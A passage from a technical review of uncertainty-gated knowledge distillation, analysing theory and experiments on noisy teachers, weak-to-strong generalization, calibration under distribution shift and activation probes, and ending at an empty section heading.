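Here $p_k$ is the true probability of class $k$, and $J_k$ measures how the student's probability for that class changes with the student's parameters. The noisy teacher gives a lower floor than labels do when $G_{\text{teacher}}<G_{\text{label}}$. With exact probabilities, $\nu=0$ and the floor disappears.

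The condition is easiest to read with two classes whose probabilities are $p$ and $1-p$ for every input. The $J$ terms then cancel, leaving

$$\nu<\frac{p(1-p)}{p^2+(1-p)^2}.$$

For the teacher to improve on the label, its noise variance has to stay below 0.5 when $p=0.5$, below about 0.11 when $p=0.9$, and below about 0.01 when $p=0.99$. So the more predictable the label is, the more accurate the teacher has to be. This matches the formula for the best share, which gives the teacher less weight when $s$ is smaller.

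In a synthetic experiment, Morad and colleagues found that the best constant weight on the teacher depended on how noisy its probabilities were. They leave setting this weight from the teacher's uncertainty to future work. They also trained students on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using Bayesian teachers, which average predictions over many sampled sets of network parameters. In one teacher-student pairing, converting an ordinary teacher in this way lowered its accuracy from 75.41% to 74.83% but raised its student's from 69.36% to 72.52%. They attribute such gains to better probability estimates. If so, a teacher's accuracy is a poor guide to how much weight to give it.

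Distribution shift is most likely to violate the assumption that the noise has mean zero. A teacher from another domain may consistently assign too much probability to one class. The student then converges to the wrong probabilities, and low gradient noise makes the convergence steadier without correcting the error.

Optimisation can also help when there are no uncertain labels to smooth. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies linear regression in which a teacher learns from labelled data and a student then learns from the teacher's predictions on fresh inputs. It splits the student's error into three parts: a mismatch between what the two models can represent, noise passed on by the teacher, and the student's own optimisation error. Within a limited number of steps, SGD learns the directions in which the inputs vary most and barely moves in the rest. A strong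 teacher's cleaner targets let the student learn some of the slower directions, which would otherwise be lost in the label noise. When the teacher is weak, the student's slowness filters out part of the noise that the teacher picked up in its own training. Neither effect needs a gate. But both models draw their inputs from the same distribution, and the filtering does not correct systematic mistakes.

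### Errors that variance does not reveal

A teacher's mean squared error is the sum of its variance and its squared bias. Sampling the teacher repeatedly reveals the variance as spread, but not the bias, which is the error that remains after averaging. A gate based on spread therefore captures only the variance part of the $m$ it needs.

The variance-weighting method of Cui and Pei has exactly this limitation. They combine the teacher's average response with the student's own, giving each a share inversely proportional to its variance. The teacher's share is

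$$w_T=\frac{\sigma_S^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_S^2},$$

with $\sigma_T^2$ for the teacher's variance and $\sigma_S^2$ for the student's. This is $s/(s+m)$ again, with the student's prediction in place of the label and variance in place of mean squared error. Cui and Pei prove that it gives the combination with the least variance. If both sources are unbiased and independent, that is also the most accurate combination.

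But suppose the true value is 10 and the teacher's answers cluster tightly around 16, with a variance of 0.1, while the student's answers centre on 10 with a variance of 1. The teacher gets a share of 0.91, and the combined target is about 15.5. In Cui and Pei's own analysis of linear regression, the student's expected error contains one term for the teacher's noise and another for the distance between the teacher's average prediction and the truth. Averaging $k$ responses divides the noise term by $k$ but does not change the other term.

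Their language-model experiment also suggests that most of the practical gain comes from sampling the teacher more often. They distilled GPT-2 into a smaller model on biomedical questions and measured how similar the student's answers were to the reference answers. The similarity was 0.319 with one teacher response per question. With three responses, it was 0.352 for plain averaging and 0.353 for variance weighting, and with five it was 0.365 for both.

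Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, analyse a teacher whose error is entirely structural. The true function, the teacher and the student are all small neural networks with one hidden layer, but the true function also depends on a factor that the teacher lacks. The parameter $\delta$ sets how much this factor matters. They prove that increasing $\delta$ has no effect on the student's training or on how closely it matches the teacher, because the missing factor never enters the teacher's outputs. The student's error on the real task still rises with $\delta$, and it rises faster when the true function has more hidden units. A falling distillation loss is therefore not evidence that the student is improving at the task.

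The same reasoning applies to gates. If $\delta$ does not change the teacher's outputs, it cannot change a weight computed from those outputs alone. An ensemble would not help if all its members lacked the factor, and only outside information such as true labels could reveal the problem.

### How a student can outgrow its teacher without a gate

A student that imitates its teacher perfectly inherits all of the teacher's error. To do better, it has to fail at imitation in a useful direction. Writing $y$ for the truth, $t$ for the teacher's prediction and $f$ for the student's,

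$$\mathbb{E}(f-y)^2=\mathbb{E}(t-y)^2+\mathbb{E}(f-t)^2-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f-t)(y-t)\big].$$

The last term is large when the student departs from the teacher in the direction of the truth. If it outweighs the middle term, the student outperforms its teacher.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give conditions under which this must happen. They call $\mathbb{E}(f-t)^2$ the misfit, the error that remains when the student has fitted the weak teacher's labels as well as it can. Their theorem is

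$$\mathbb{E}(f-y)^2\le\mathbb{E}(t-y)^2-\mathbb{E}(f-t)^2,$$

so the student improves on its teacher by at least the misfit. The proof is geometric. The student's possible functions form a convex set, meaning that the set contains every weighted average of its members. Training finds the point in that set nearest to the teacher. If the truth is also in the set, moving from the teacher to the nearest point always brings the student closer to the truth.

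In a toy example, the right answer is 0 for every input, and the student can only give one constant answer. The teacher answers 0 on 90% of inputs and 10 on the rest, so its mean squared error is 10. The constant that best fits the teacher's answers is 1. The student's misfit to the teacher is then $0.9\times1+0.1\times81=9$, and its own error is 1, which equals the teacher's error minus the misfit. The student does better because it can't reproduce the pattern of the teacher's mistakes.

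The theorem's guaranteed gain is zero for a student flexible enough to copy every weak label, because that student has no misfit. A large misfit indicates a gain only if the student can represent the true function. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles, making the model with the better internal representation the teacher, the misfit matched the student's loss of accuracy instead of its gain.

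The theorem assumes squared loss, a convex set of student functions that contains the truth, and enough data to find the best fit. A linear layer trained on top of a fixed network satisfies the convexity condition. A second theorem allows for a student that can only approximate the truth and for a finite sample, but adds error terms. These terms can matter. On a dataset of molecular properties, the teacher's error minus the misfit was 0.90 for the best of eight students, whose actual error was 1.07. Teacher error minus misfit was still useful for choosing among the students, since the student with the lowest value also had the lowest error. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to a wider family of losses that covers classification with cross-entropy. It also weakens the convexity condition by averaging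 several strong models, with an error term that vanishes as the number of models grows.

The theorem puts no restriction on the teacher, so the student will outperform even a teacher trained in a different domain, although improving on a very bad teacher may not be worth much. The guarantee doesn't hold under distribution shift between the student's training data and the data it is later used on, because the theorem measures every error on the same distribution. For example, if the toy student is later tested only on inputs where the teacher was right, the teacher's error is 0 and the student's is 1.

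A gate can cause the same problem. When there is no label term, weighting the examples is equivalent to training on a different mixture of them, so the guarantee covers only that mixture. In the toy case, if the gate closes on the 10% of answers that are bad, the student correctly answers 0. If it closes on the 90% that are good, the student answers 10 everywhere and has an error of 100 on the original data, ten times the teacher's.

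Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) treat gating more directly in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Their teacher labels some inputs and abstains on the rest, as a teacher with a hard threshold would, and the student gets nothing in place of the missing labels. They ask when the student can correct the teacher's wrong labels and when it can do well on the inputs the teacher skipped.

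Their answer depends on neighbouring inputs, such as paraphrases of the same text. Suppose the student usually gives neighbours the same answer, and wrongly labelled inputs have many correctly labelled neighbours. To copy the teacher's mistakes, the student would then also have to get many of those neighbours wrong, which would raise its training loss. Lang and colleagues call the neighbour condition expansion and measure it with a number $c$: any large enough group of inputs on one side must have neighbours that make up at least $c$ times as large a fraction of the other side. Within one class, if the teacher mislabels a fraction $\alpha$ of the inputs it covers and the student always agrees with itself on neighbours, the bound is

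$$\text{student's error}\le\text{disagreement with teacher}+\alpha\big(1-\tfrac32c\big).$$

With $\alpha=0.2$, $c=0.8$ and a disagreement of 0.15, the student's error is at most 0.11, about half the teacher's. Without expansion, the bound would be 0.35. A further term accounts for inputs on which the student is inconsistent, and a second theorem gives a similar bound for inputs the teacher did not label.

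They checked this on film reviews with a very crude teacher, a rule that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" more often than "horrible", labels it negative in the reverse case, and otherwise abstains. The student was a linear classifier on top of a pretrained text model, and its error rates given here are the worst of five runs. Among the negative reviews that the rule covered, the rule was wrong on 11% and the student on 4%. Among the positive ones, the rule was wrong on 33% and the student on 35%, so the student didn't correct the rule there, nor had the bound predicted that it would. On reviews that the rule skipped, the student was wrong on 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones, much better than guessing. A student can therefore still learn to classify the kinds of examples that are discarded because the teacher is uncertain. But as Lang and colleagues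 point out, a student that only counts words could fit the rule perfectly by learning only those two words. It would then copy every mistake and do no better than chance on the skipped reviews.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) builds on this analysis and traces the effect to examples that contain both an easy pattern and a hard one. For example, a review might contain the word "horrible" along with subtler complaints. The teacher uses the word to label the review correctly, and the student learns from that labeled review to recognize the subtler language. The student can then use what it learned to classify reviews that don't contain the word.

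Distribution shift can break two of the conditions that Lang and colleagues require. First, the teacher must be right on more than half of the covered inputs in every class. A teacher facing unfamiliar data can easily fail this for one class while its overall accuracy still looks acceptable, and then most of the neighbours that should correct a mistake share it. Second, the skipped inputs must have neighbours among the covered ones. A gate is supposed to handle unfamiliar examples under shift, but if it skips a whole group of them that resemble nothing the teacher is confident about, $c$ is close to zero and the bound becomes useless.

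### When the teacher's uncertainty protects the student

Adversarial distillation trains a student on inputs altered to fool it, with targets from a teacher that already resists such attacks. In this setting, an uncertain target can be better for the student than a confident and correct one. Results vary greatly with the choice of teacher, and a more robust teacher sometimes produces a less robust student.

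Lee and Chung (*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, 2026) trace this to training examples that the student can't learn robustly. With a mid-sized image network, all 60 models they trained failed on the same 5,217 training images, even at each model's best point in training. With a much larger network, the number was 1,559. Whether an example is learnable thus depends on the student as well as the image.

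Their theory uses a student that cannot represent the feature needed for these examples. If the student assigns the correct class a probability $\hat p$ and the teacher assigns it $p$, the gradient on the student's score is $\hat p-p$. Without the feature, the student starts near $\hat p=0.5$. If the teacher is also at 0.5, there is almost no gradient and the student barely changes. If the teacher is close to 1, the gradient stays large until the student raises $\hat p$, which it can do only by memorising random noise in the individual example. An attacker can then exploit what the student has memorised. Lee and Chung prove that, with long enough training, robust test error goes to zero under the uncertain teacher and to at least about one half under the confident one.

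They also compared two published teachers across five distillation methods. The confident teacher had an average entropy of 0.059 on the unlearnable images, and the uncertain one had 1.882. Under a standard suite of attacks, the confident teacher's students averaged 40.7% accuracy and the uncertain teacher's students averaged 50.6%. Two teachers can differ in many ways besides entropy, but the same relationship appeared across a larger collection of public models. The theory is more idealised than these experiments. It assumes that the student cannot detect the difficult feature at all and that only a few examples depend on it.

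This analysis reverses the usual advice for a gate. The confident teacher is correct on the unlearnable examples, so both the formula for the best share and an entropy gate would give it a high weight there. If the teacher is uncertain on these examples, an entropy gate shifts weight from the teacher to the true label. But a hard label has the same effect on the student as a confident teacher, and Lee and Chung prove that training on hard labels leads to the same memorisation. The gate would therefore remove the uncertain target that was preventing memorisation. A gate with no label term would be safer here because it would drop the example, and training without any unlearnable examples also avoids the problem in their model.

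## Measurements of whether a teacher's uncertainty predicts its errors

Researchers can measure how well a teacher's uncertainty predicts its errors without training a student. They run the teacher on questions with known answers and check whether its uncertain answers are the wrong ones.

### Four ways to score the signal

Suppose a teacher answers five questions with confidences of 95%, 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%, and gets the 80% and 60% ones wrong. Four common measures describe different features of these results.

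- Correlation: if a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right one as 0, the correlation between uncertainty and error is 0.57.
- AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC): this is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. That holds for five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5.
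- Calibration error: the average confidence is 79% but the accuracy is 60%, a gap of 0.19.
- Accuracy of the retained subset: the two most confident answers are both right, so keeping only those raises accuracy from 60% to 100%.

Expected calibration error sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|.$$

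In the example, lowering every confidence by 19 points would close the overall gap but leave the AUC at 0.83, because the ranking would stay the same. A teacher can therefore become better calibrated without its uncertainty becoming a better predictor of its errors. A gate needs a good ranking, and if it uses a fixed threshold or formula, a given level of uncertainty must also mean the same thing on new data.

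### Entropy and error in the GRACE study

GRACE is a method for compressing vision-language models. Chen, Habibian and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Relational Alignment via Confidence-based Distillation for Efficient VLMs*, support the method's entropy gate with a measurement on ScienceQA, a set of science questions. The entropy of their teacher, LLaVA-1.5 13B, had a correlation of 0.484 with its errors across individual questions. They then sorted the questions into ten equal groups by entropy and fitted a line to the groups' error rates, which accounted for 90% of the variation between groups ($R^2$ = 0.901).

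The binned $R^2$ is much higher because each group contains both right and wrong answers at nearly the same entropy, and averaging removes most of this variation. For individual answers, entropy explains about 23% of the variation in error ($0.484^2$). In an extreme case, if the error rate rose evenly from 1% in the lowest-entropy group to 10% in the highest, a line would fit the group averages perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 1, but the correlation between group and individual error would be only 0.13.

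A gate sets a weight for each example, so its success depends on the per-example correlation between the teacher's entropy and its errors. LLaVA-1.5 13B gets about 28% of ScienceQA wrong. At that error rate, a correlation of 0.48 could arise if the teacher got almost nothing wrong in the lowest-entropy group and about 60% wrong in the highest. Entropy would then be a useful signal, but about 40% of the answers the gate discounted most would be right.

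Chen and colleagues also appeal to Fano's inequality, which limits how well anyone can guess a label from incomplete evidence. With $K$ possible labels and entropy in bits, the error probability is at least

$$\frac{H-1}{\log_2 K}.$$

Here $H$ is the real uncertainty about the label given the teacher's output. Chen and colleagues replace it with the entropy of the teacher's own probabilities, which assumes those probabilities are right. The inequality also puts no upper limit on errors at low entropy, and with four options it gives no information below 1 bit.

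GRACE's students did improve. A 7B student's average score over several benchmarks rose from 66.5 to 69.0, almost level with the teacher's 69.1. But the method keeps a loss on the true labels and adds several other components, so this result doesn't isolate the gate. A separate comparison does, using a different pair of models (Qwen2-VL, 7B teacher and 2B student) and ordinary KL distillation:

| Training | Average score on three benchmarks |
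|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 72.7 |
| Distillation without a gate | 74.8 |
| Hard entropy threshold | 72.3 |
| Exponential entropy gate | 76.2 |

The hard threshold removed all the benefit of distillation. Chen and colleagues suggest that the threshold discarded partly informative tokens along with the bad ones.

The exponential gate's gain of 1.4 points is harder to explain. Because the gate divides entropy by the logarithm of the vocabulary size, it suppresses very little, much like the linear gate with a large vocabulary. With 150,000 tokens, even tripling its strength would give the confident and spread outputs described earlier weights of 0.91 and 0.76, yet Chen and colleagues found lower scores at that setting and attributed them to excessive suppression. A run with shuffled weights would help show whether the weights' link to entropy matters.

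The correlation was also measured on LLaVA's answers to exam-like questions, but the gate acts on every token of a training set of mostly image descriptions, where several wordings are often acceptable. Neither the correlation nor the comparison of gates tests distribution shift.

### Confidence under shift

The standard early study is *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019). They trained classifiers on ordinary data and tested them on increasingly distorted versions of it. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, at five intensities. In a dataset of advertising clicks, they randomly replaced some input values. The table gives the median and then the upper quartile of the expected calibration error across the distorted test sets.

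| Method | CIFAR-10 photographs | ImageNet photographs | Ad clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.097 / 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.113 / 0.149 |
| Dropout | 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.085 / 0.116 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.100 / 0.141 |

Temperature scaling here uses a single temperature chosen on held-out familiar data. Dropout averages many runs of one network, with random parts switched off in each run. On photographs, temperature scaling helped under mild shift but left large errors under severe shift, where ensembles did best. Five networks gave most of the ensemble's benefit. But on ad clicks, the ensemble was no better calibrated than a single network.

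Two other experiments by Ovadia and colleagues are more relevant to gates. On newsgroup posts, only ensembles consistently had higher entropy on unfamiliar topics than on familiar ones. An entropy gate relies on that difference. On bacterial DNA, the test data mixed familiar kinds of bacteria with kinds the classifier had no label for. Among predictions made with at least 90% confidence, even the best method got fewer than 65% right, so more than a third of the labels passed by a gate with a 90% threshold would have been wrong.

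Calibration looks somewhat better in later work on natural shifts. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested 420 classifiers on eight tasks with changes such as new hospitals, scanners and locations. Ensembles again improved calibration under shift, and classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models were much better calibrated than those trained from scratch. For single models, the most effective fix was to include some unrelated texture images when fitting the temperature, with a target that gave every class equal probability. This often worsened calibration on familiar data, which makes sense because one temperature applies to every input and the texture images push it towards less confidence everywhere. A gate that used this confidence would give less weight to the teacher's good answers as well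 as its bad ones.

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured both the ranking and the calibration. They put simple classifiers on top of 16 fixed image encoders and tested the same classifiers on clean and artificially degraded satellite images. To score the ranking, they dropped the least confident answers step by step, averaged the error rate of the remaining answers over the steps, and subtracted the lowest average that any ranking could achieve. This excess risk is 0 for a perfect ranking and about $-a\ln a$ for a random one, where $a$ is the model's accuracy. The last row here uses that formula.

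| | Clean | Cloud, grade 3 of 5 | Cloud, grade 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Excess risk, ranking by confidence | 0.038 | 0.187 | 0.201 |
| Excess risk, random ranking (approximate) | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

Lehmann and colleagues conclude that dropping uncertain answers cannot solve the problem of confident errors, partly because dropping the least confident 10% stopped raising accuracy under severe shift. But when accuracy is low, dropping a tenth of the answers can't raise it much. At 15% accuracy, even a perfect choice of which answers to drop would raise it only to 17%. Ranking answers by confidence still removed about half of the excess risk of a random ranking at grade 3, down from about three quarters on clean images, so the ranking became much worse but not useless.

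The level of confidence held up less well. For encoders pretrained on satellite images, calibration error reached 0.400 at grade 3, and temperature scaling fitted on clean images left it at 0.403. A gate with a threshold chosen on clean data would therefore pass many wrong labels. A gate that ranked examples within the cloudy data could use whatever ranking information remained, but it would not detect that two thirds of the labels were wrong. Replacing the classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled calibration error on clean images. The encoders' calibration ranking on clean images barely predicted their ranking at grade 3 (a rank correlation of 0.07), so it could not be used to pick a good teacher in advance.

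A possible reason is that corruption barely changes some encoders' internal representations, so the classifier on top stays confident. Encoders pretrained on satellite images changed their representations less under corruption than encoders pretrained on ordinary photographs, and they made more confident errors. The evidence is correlational, and one encoder, Panopticon, was the least overconfident of all even though its representations also changed little.

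Conformal sets have the same problem. *Conformal Cross-Modal Active Learning* (Nguyen, Jung and colleagues, 2026) uses label sets from a vision-language teacher to choose which images people should label, and describes this guidance as robust even under severe miscalibration or distribution shift. That robustness again requires calibration examples from the new data. The experiments also choose the cutoff so that the teacher's sets contain three labels on average. Reliable and unreliable teachers would then have the same average set size, so set sizes can rank images but cannot show that a teacher is bad overall. Even the ranking may be poor, as it was in the corrupted-image comparison from *Audited Conformal Prediction*.

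### Reading the teacher's activations

Entropy has a further weakness in language models, because uncertainty about the next token may be a poor predictor of whether the final answer will be right. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) compares entropy with a linear probe, the simplest kind of correctness predictor that uses a model's activations. After eight tokens of reasoning, entropy and text length together reached an AUC of 0.59, more than 0.21 below the probe. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted whether a model's program would pass its tests before the model had written any of it. The probe's AUC was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length, but it was trained and tested on tasks from the same benchmark.

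How well a probe survives a shift depends on what changes. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, changed one aspect of the data at a time. They showed four language models medical exam questions with a supplied answer, half of them wrong, and trained probes to tell which were correct. The average AUC on new questions from the same exam collection was 0.775. The change from there depended on the kind of shift:

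| Change from the training questions | Average change in AUC |
|---|---|
| Unseen medical specialties | −0.03 |
| Same questions in other writing styles | −0.10 |
| MMLU-medical, another exam collection | −0.12 |
| MedMCQA, another exam collection | −0.21 |

On MedMCQA, the probes scored between 0.52 and 0.60, not far above guessing. Rewriting the questions in the style of the training exam made no difference, so the unfamiliar format was not the cause. Mishra and colleagues suspect the cause was the way MedMCQA's wrong answers were constructed. The probes were also badly calibrated, with an average error of 0.341 before correction and 0.135 after it, so a gate could not use their scores directly as probabilities that the teacher is right.

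Token entropy did no better than chance on average in this study, but the comparison is unfair to entropy because the probes judged answers that somebody else had supplied, while entropy describes the model's uncertainty about its own text. A simpler method is to ask the model whether the answer was correct and use the probability of "yes" as the score. This needed no labelled training examples and did almost as well as the probes on the two larger models, with an AUC within 0.01 of theirs.

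Other probes have transferred better. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia questions to predict, before a model answered, whether it would be right. The probes also worked on other knowledge datasets, and they predicted correctness better than the confidence the models stated in words. Since transfer varies, a probe has to be tested for each teacher and dataset, which again takes labels from the new data. The same caution applies to neural trust functions trained to judge weak teachers, and to teachers that score text a student wrote.

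### Confident errors, needless doubt and ambiguity

Two teachers with the same AUC can fail in quite different ways, and the kind of failure determines which gates stop working.

No gate that relies only on the teacher's output, including a conformal one, can catch confident errors, and ensembles miss the confident errors that all their members share. In the satellite experiments, an average of 9.9% of the test images were misclassified with more than 90% confidence and had also shifted by more than the median amount in the encoder's representation. That figure excludes any confident errors among the images that shifted less.

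Activation probes might do better here. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports how well two signals separate confident errors from uncertain ones in three language models. Entropy had AUCs of 0.69 to 0.87, and a probe had AUCs of 0.59 to 0.71. The probe's lower scores may be an advantage for a gate, since a signal that gives both kinds of error similar scores could close the gate on both. The signal would still have to rank both kinds of error below correct answers.

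Correct but uncertain outputs cause the opposite problem, because the gate discards outputs the student should learn from. The GRACE comparison suggests that hard thresholds lose the most this way, while a gradual gate lets the student learn something from these outputs. The probes of Mishra and colleagues also systematically rejected correct sentences that contained an explicit negation. Lowering a teacher's confidence across the board to limit confident errors makes more of its correct outputs uncertain.

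Gates based on entropy, conformal set size or an ensemble's votes fail on ambiguous inputs. But an ensemble's mutual information should stay low on these inputs, provided each member represents the full range of answers.

Ambiguous questions can make entropy look like a better predictor of error than it is. Suppose a benchmark asks for an animal that lives in the desert and accepts only "camel". A model that answers "scorpion" with high entropy, because many answers are valid, is marked wrong, and this raises the measured correlation between entropy and error. A gate based on entropy would then discount a good target, and a probe trained on those marks would learn to treat valid answers as errors.

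### From the signal to the student

All these measurements describe the teacher, and usually only its top answer, but the effect of a gate also depends on the student. Morad and colleagues' less accurate teacher and Lee and Chung's less confident one produced the better students, which an AUC would not have predicted.

The pattern of a teacher's errors matters as well as their number. Suppose a teacher labels 1,000 images and gets 250 wrong. Of these errors, 200 are random, and the teacher is uncertain about them. The other 50 are all images of one rare species, which the teacher confidently gives the same wrong name. An entropy gate that removed only the 200 random errors would raise the accuracy of the retained labels from 75% to 94%. But a student with enough data could have averaged out those errors without the gate, and it would still learn the wrong name for the rare species with the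 gate in place.

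## Training experiments in which the student also has true labels

When every training example has a true label, a gated student should do at least as well as a student trained on the labels alone. But the largest gains in these experiments are over a student that gave a bad teacher full weight, which is an easier baseline to beat.

### Photographs with added noise

Liu and colleagues tested the first version of *AUKT* on CIFAR-100. They used teachers trained on clean photographs and added Gaussian noise to some images in the students' training and test sets. The milder condition added noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 30% of the images, and the stronger one added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to 40%. The student learned from the true label of every image, and the teacher's term applied only to images whose conformal set contained a single label.

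The table gives test accuracy under the stronger noise, in percent. The names are those of standard image networks.

| Teacher → student | Teacher | Labels only | Plain distillation | Gated distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet110 → ResNet20 | 58.78 | 66.70 | 65.96 | 67.47 |
| ResNet56 → ResNet20 | 56.23 | 66.70 | 65.56 | 67.39 |
| ResNet32×4 → ResNet8×4 | 62.61 | 69.14 | 68.06 | 68.92 |
| VGG13 → VGG8 | 61.47 | 67.08 | 66.51 | 67.31 |
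| WRN-40-2 → WRN-40-1 | 58.76 | 69.12 | 68.80 | 69.73 |
| WRN-40-2 → WRN-16-2 | 58.76 | 70.59 | 69.06 | 70.82 |

Every teacher did worse than the student trained on labels alone, which had the advantage of seeing noisy images in training. Compared with that student, plain distillation lowered accuracy in all six pairs, by 0.90 points on average. Adding the gate raised the average by 1.28 points, about 70% of which only recovered what plain distillation had lost. The other 0.39 points were a gain over training on labels alone. The gated student beat the labels-only student in five pairs and lost in one, 68.92 to 69.14.

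Under the milder noise, four of the six teachers were better than the labels-only student. Plain distillation averaged 0.14 points more than labels alone, and the gate added another 0.54. As the noise grew, the gate's advantage over plain distillation rose from 0.54 to 1.28 points, because the worse teachers did more damage without the gate. Its advantage over labels alone fell from 0.68 to 0.39, because those teachers had less useful information to pass on.

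Liu and colleagues also tried the gate with three methods that match the networks' internal features instead of their output probabilities. The gate raised accuracy in every pair at both noise levels, usually by less than a point. Some of the printed gains don't match the accuracies beside them (an increase from 66.58 to 67.58 is printed as 0.20), so the differences given here are all calculated from the accuracies.

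### A later version with a much weaker baseline

The later version, which Liu and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, repeats the stronger-noise experiment with the exponential gate and four runs for each result. These are the averages over the same six pairs:

| | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 59.4 | 59.4 |
| Labels only | 68.2 | 68.1 |
| Plain distillation | 67.3 | 58.5 |
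| Gated distillation | 68.6 | 68.2 |

The gate's average gain over plain distillation rose from 1.3 points to 9.6 because the plain students lost almost nine points. The gated students also became slightly less accurate. They beat students trained on labels alone in four of the six pairs, and their average lead was 0.06 points. For ResNet110 and ResNet20, the scores were 66.53 with the gated teacher and 66.51 with no teacher. These two methods are effectively tied, since the gated students' standard deviations ranged from 0.18 to 0.55.

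The new gate can't explain why plain distillation got so much worse, because the plain students were trained without one. Liu and colleagues also doubled the batch size from 64 to 128, but that seems unlikely to account for a nine-point drop. A more likely explanation is that the teacher's term dominated the loss in the later runs, since the plain students now averaged within a point of their teachers, whereas in the first version they had stayed close to the labels-only students. If so, a change in the constant settings moved the ungated student by almost nine points, nearly as much as the gate did.

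The lack of a student with a smaller constant teacher weight is therefore a serious gap. Other results also suggest that the teacher simply had too much influence. Accuracy generally rose as Liu and colleagues made the exponential gate steeper, until the gains stopped at the setting they chose. The all-or-nothing gate scored 66.52 on the first pair, so the gate's shape hardly mattered. The missing comparison would not be hard to add. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026), a study of simulated driving, tests its gate alongside fixed teacher weights of 0.01 and 0.1.

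Other results in the later version are better evidence that a bad teacher can still help. One distillation method, LS-KD, standardises both networks' raw scores before comparing them. With the gate, students trained this way averaged 69.2% and beat the labels-only students in all six pairs, by about 1.1 points on average. Students trained with PKT, one of the feature-matching methods, did equally well with the gate. Without it, they were already level with the labels-only students, at 68.3%, so the 0.9 points the gate added can't have come from undoing harm from the teacher.

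The gated students also scored about 1.2 points higher in all three pairs where teacher and student had different architectures. In one of those pairs, though, plain distillation lowered the MobileNet-V2 student's score from 56.47% with labels alone to 53.08%, even though its VGG13 teacher scored 61.47%. This again suggests that the settings were as much to blame as the teacher.

### Conformal sets against other uncertainty measures

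The later version also compares the conformal gate with other ways of weighting the teacher. Averaged over the six pairs, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain distillation | 58.5 |
| Weighted by entropy | 62.2 |
| Weighted by the teacher's top probability | 62.5 |
| Weighted using dropout | 67.1 |
| EA-KD, another entropy-based reweighting | 68.1 |
| Conformal gate | 68.2 |
| Labels only | 68.1 |

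Liu and colleagues conclude that the conformal gate outperforms the alternatives because entropy and similar measures are overconfident under shift. But EA-KD beat the conformal gate in three of the six pairs, and dropout beat it in two. The conformal gate's clear advantage over dropout is shorter training time. An epoch, one pass through the training data, took 7.0 seconds with the conformal gate, 44.9 with dropout and 6.9 with plain distillation.

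The simple entropy gate did much worse, but perhaps only because it discounted the teacher less. With 100 classes, the linear entropy gate described earlier would still give a weight of 0.76 to a teacher output spread almost evenly over three classes. The exponential conformal gate can lower the weight much further, and Liu and colleagues tuned its steepness. Comparing the uncertainty measures themselves would require each gate to give the teacher the same average weight.

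### What the noise experiments leave open

None of these experiments shuffles the gate's weights among the images. Without that control, we can't tell whether the gate picked out the images the teacher got wrong or would have worked just as well on a random selection.

The labels-only student is also weaker than it needed to be, because it trained without the 5,000 labelled images set aside for calibration. Someone training without a teacher could use those images too, and the 11% increase in training data might erase the gated student's lead of a few tenths of a point.

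If every training image has a label, a simpler gate can use the labels to find the teacher's errors instead of estimating where they are. It would ignore the teacher wherever the teacher's top answer contradicts the label, which would catch even the confident errors that conformal sets miss. It might discard too much, since *Extracurricular Learning* found that soft labels can be useful even when the top answer is wrong. But it needs no calibration set, so a conformal gate should have to outperform it to justify the calibration.

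Added noise is also an easy kind of shift for a gate to handle, because it affects a random 40% of the images and leaves the rest untouched. The teacher stays accurate on the clean images but becomes inaccurate on the noisy ones. If a teacher is right on 75% of the clean test images, for example, an overall accuracy of 58.78% means that it is right on only about 34% of the noisy ones. A gate can therefore do well just by detecting noise. When a hospital changes its scanner, every image changes at once, so there is no unaffected group on which the gate could give the teacher more weight.

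The teachers had probably also seen the clean originals, since CIFAR-100 has only 50,000 training images and the students trained on partly noisy copies of them. On the untouched copies, a teacher would then be tested on its own training data, so its accuracy and confidence would be unusually high. This would make the clean and noisy images even easier to separate. It would also weaken the conformal guarantee for the noisy images, where the student most needs protection. If the sets contain the true label for practically every clean image, 90% coverage overall means only 75% coverage on the noisy ones.

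The students' training and test sets contain the same proportion of noisy images. The experiments therefore test the effect of a shift between the teacher's data and the students', but not of a shift between the students' training and test data.

### A few labels and many guesses

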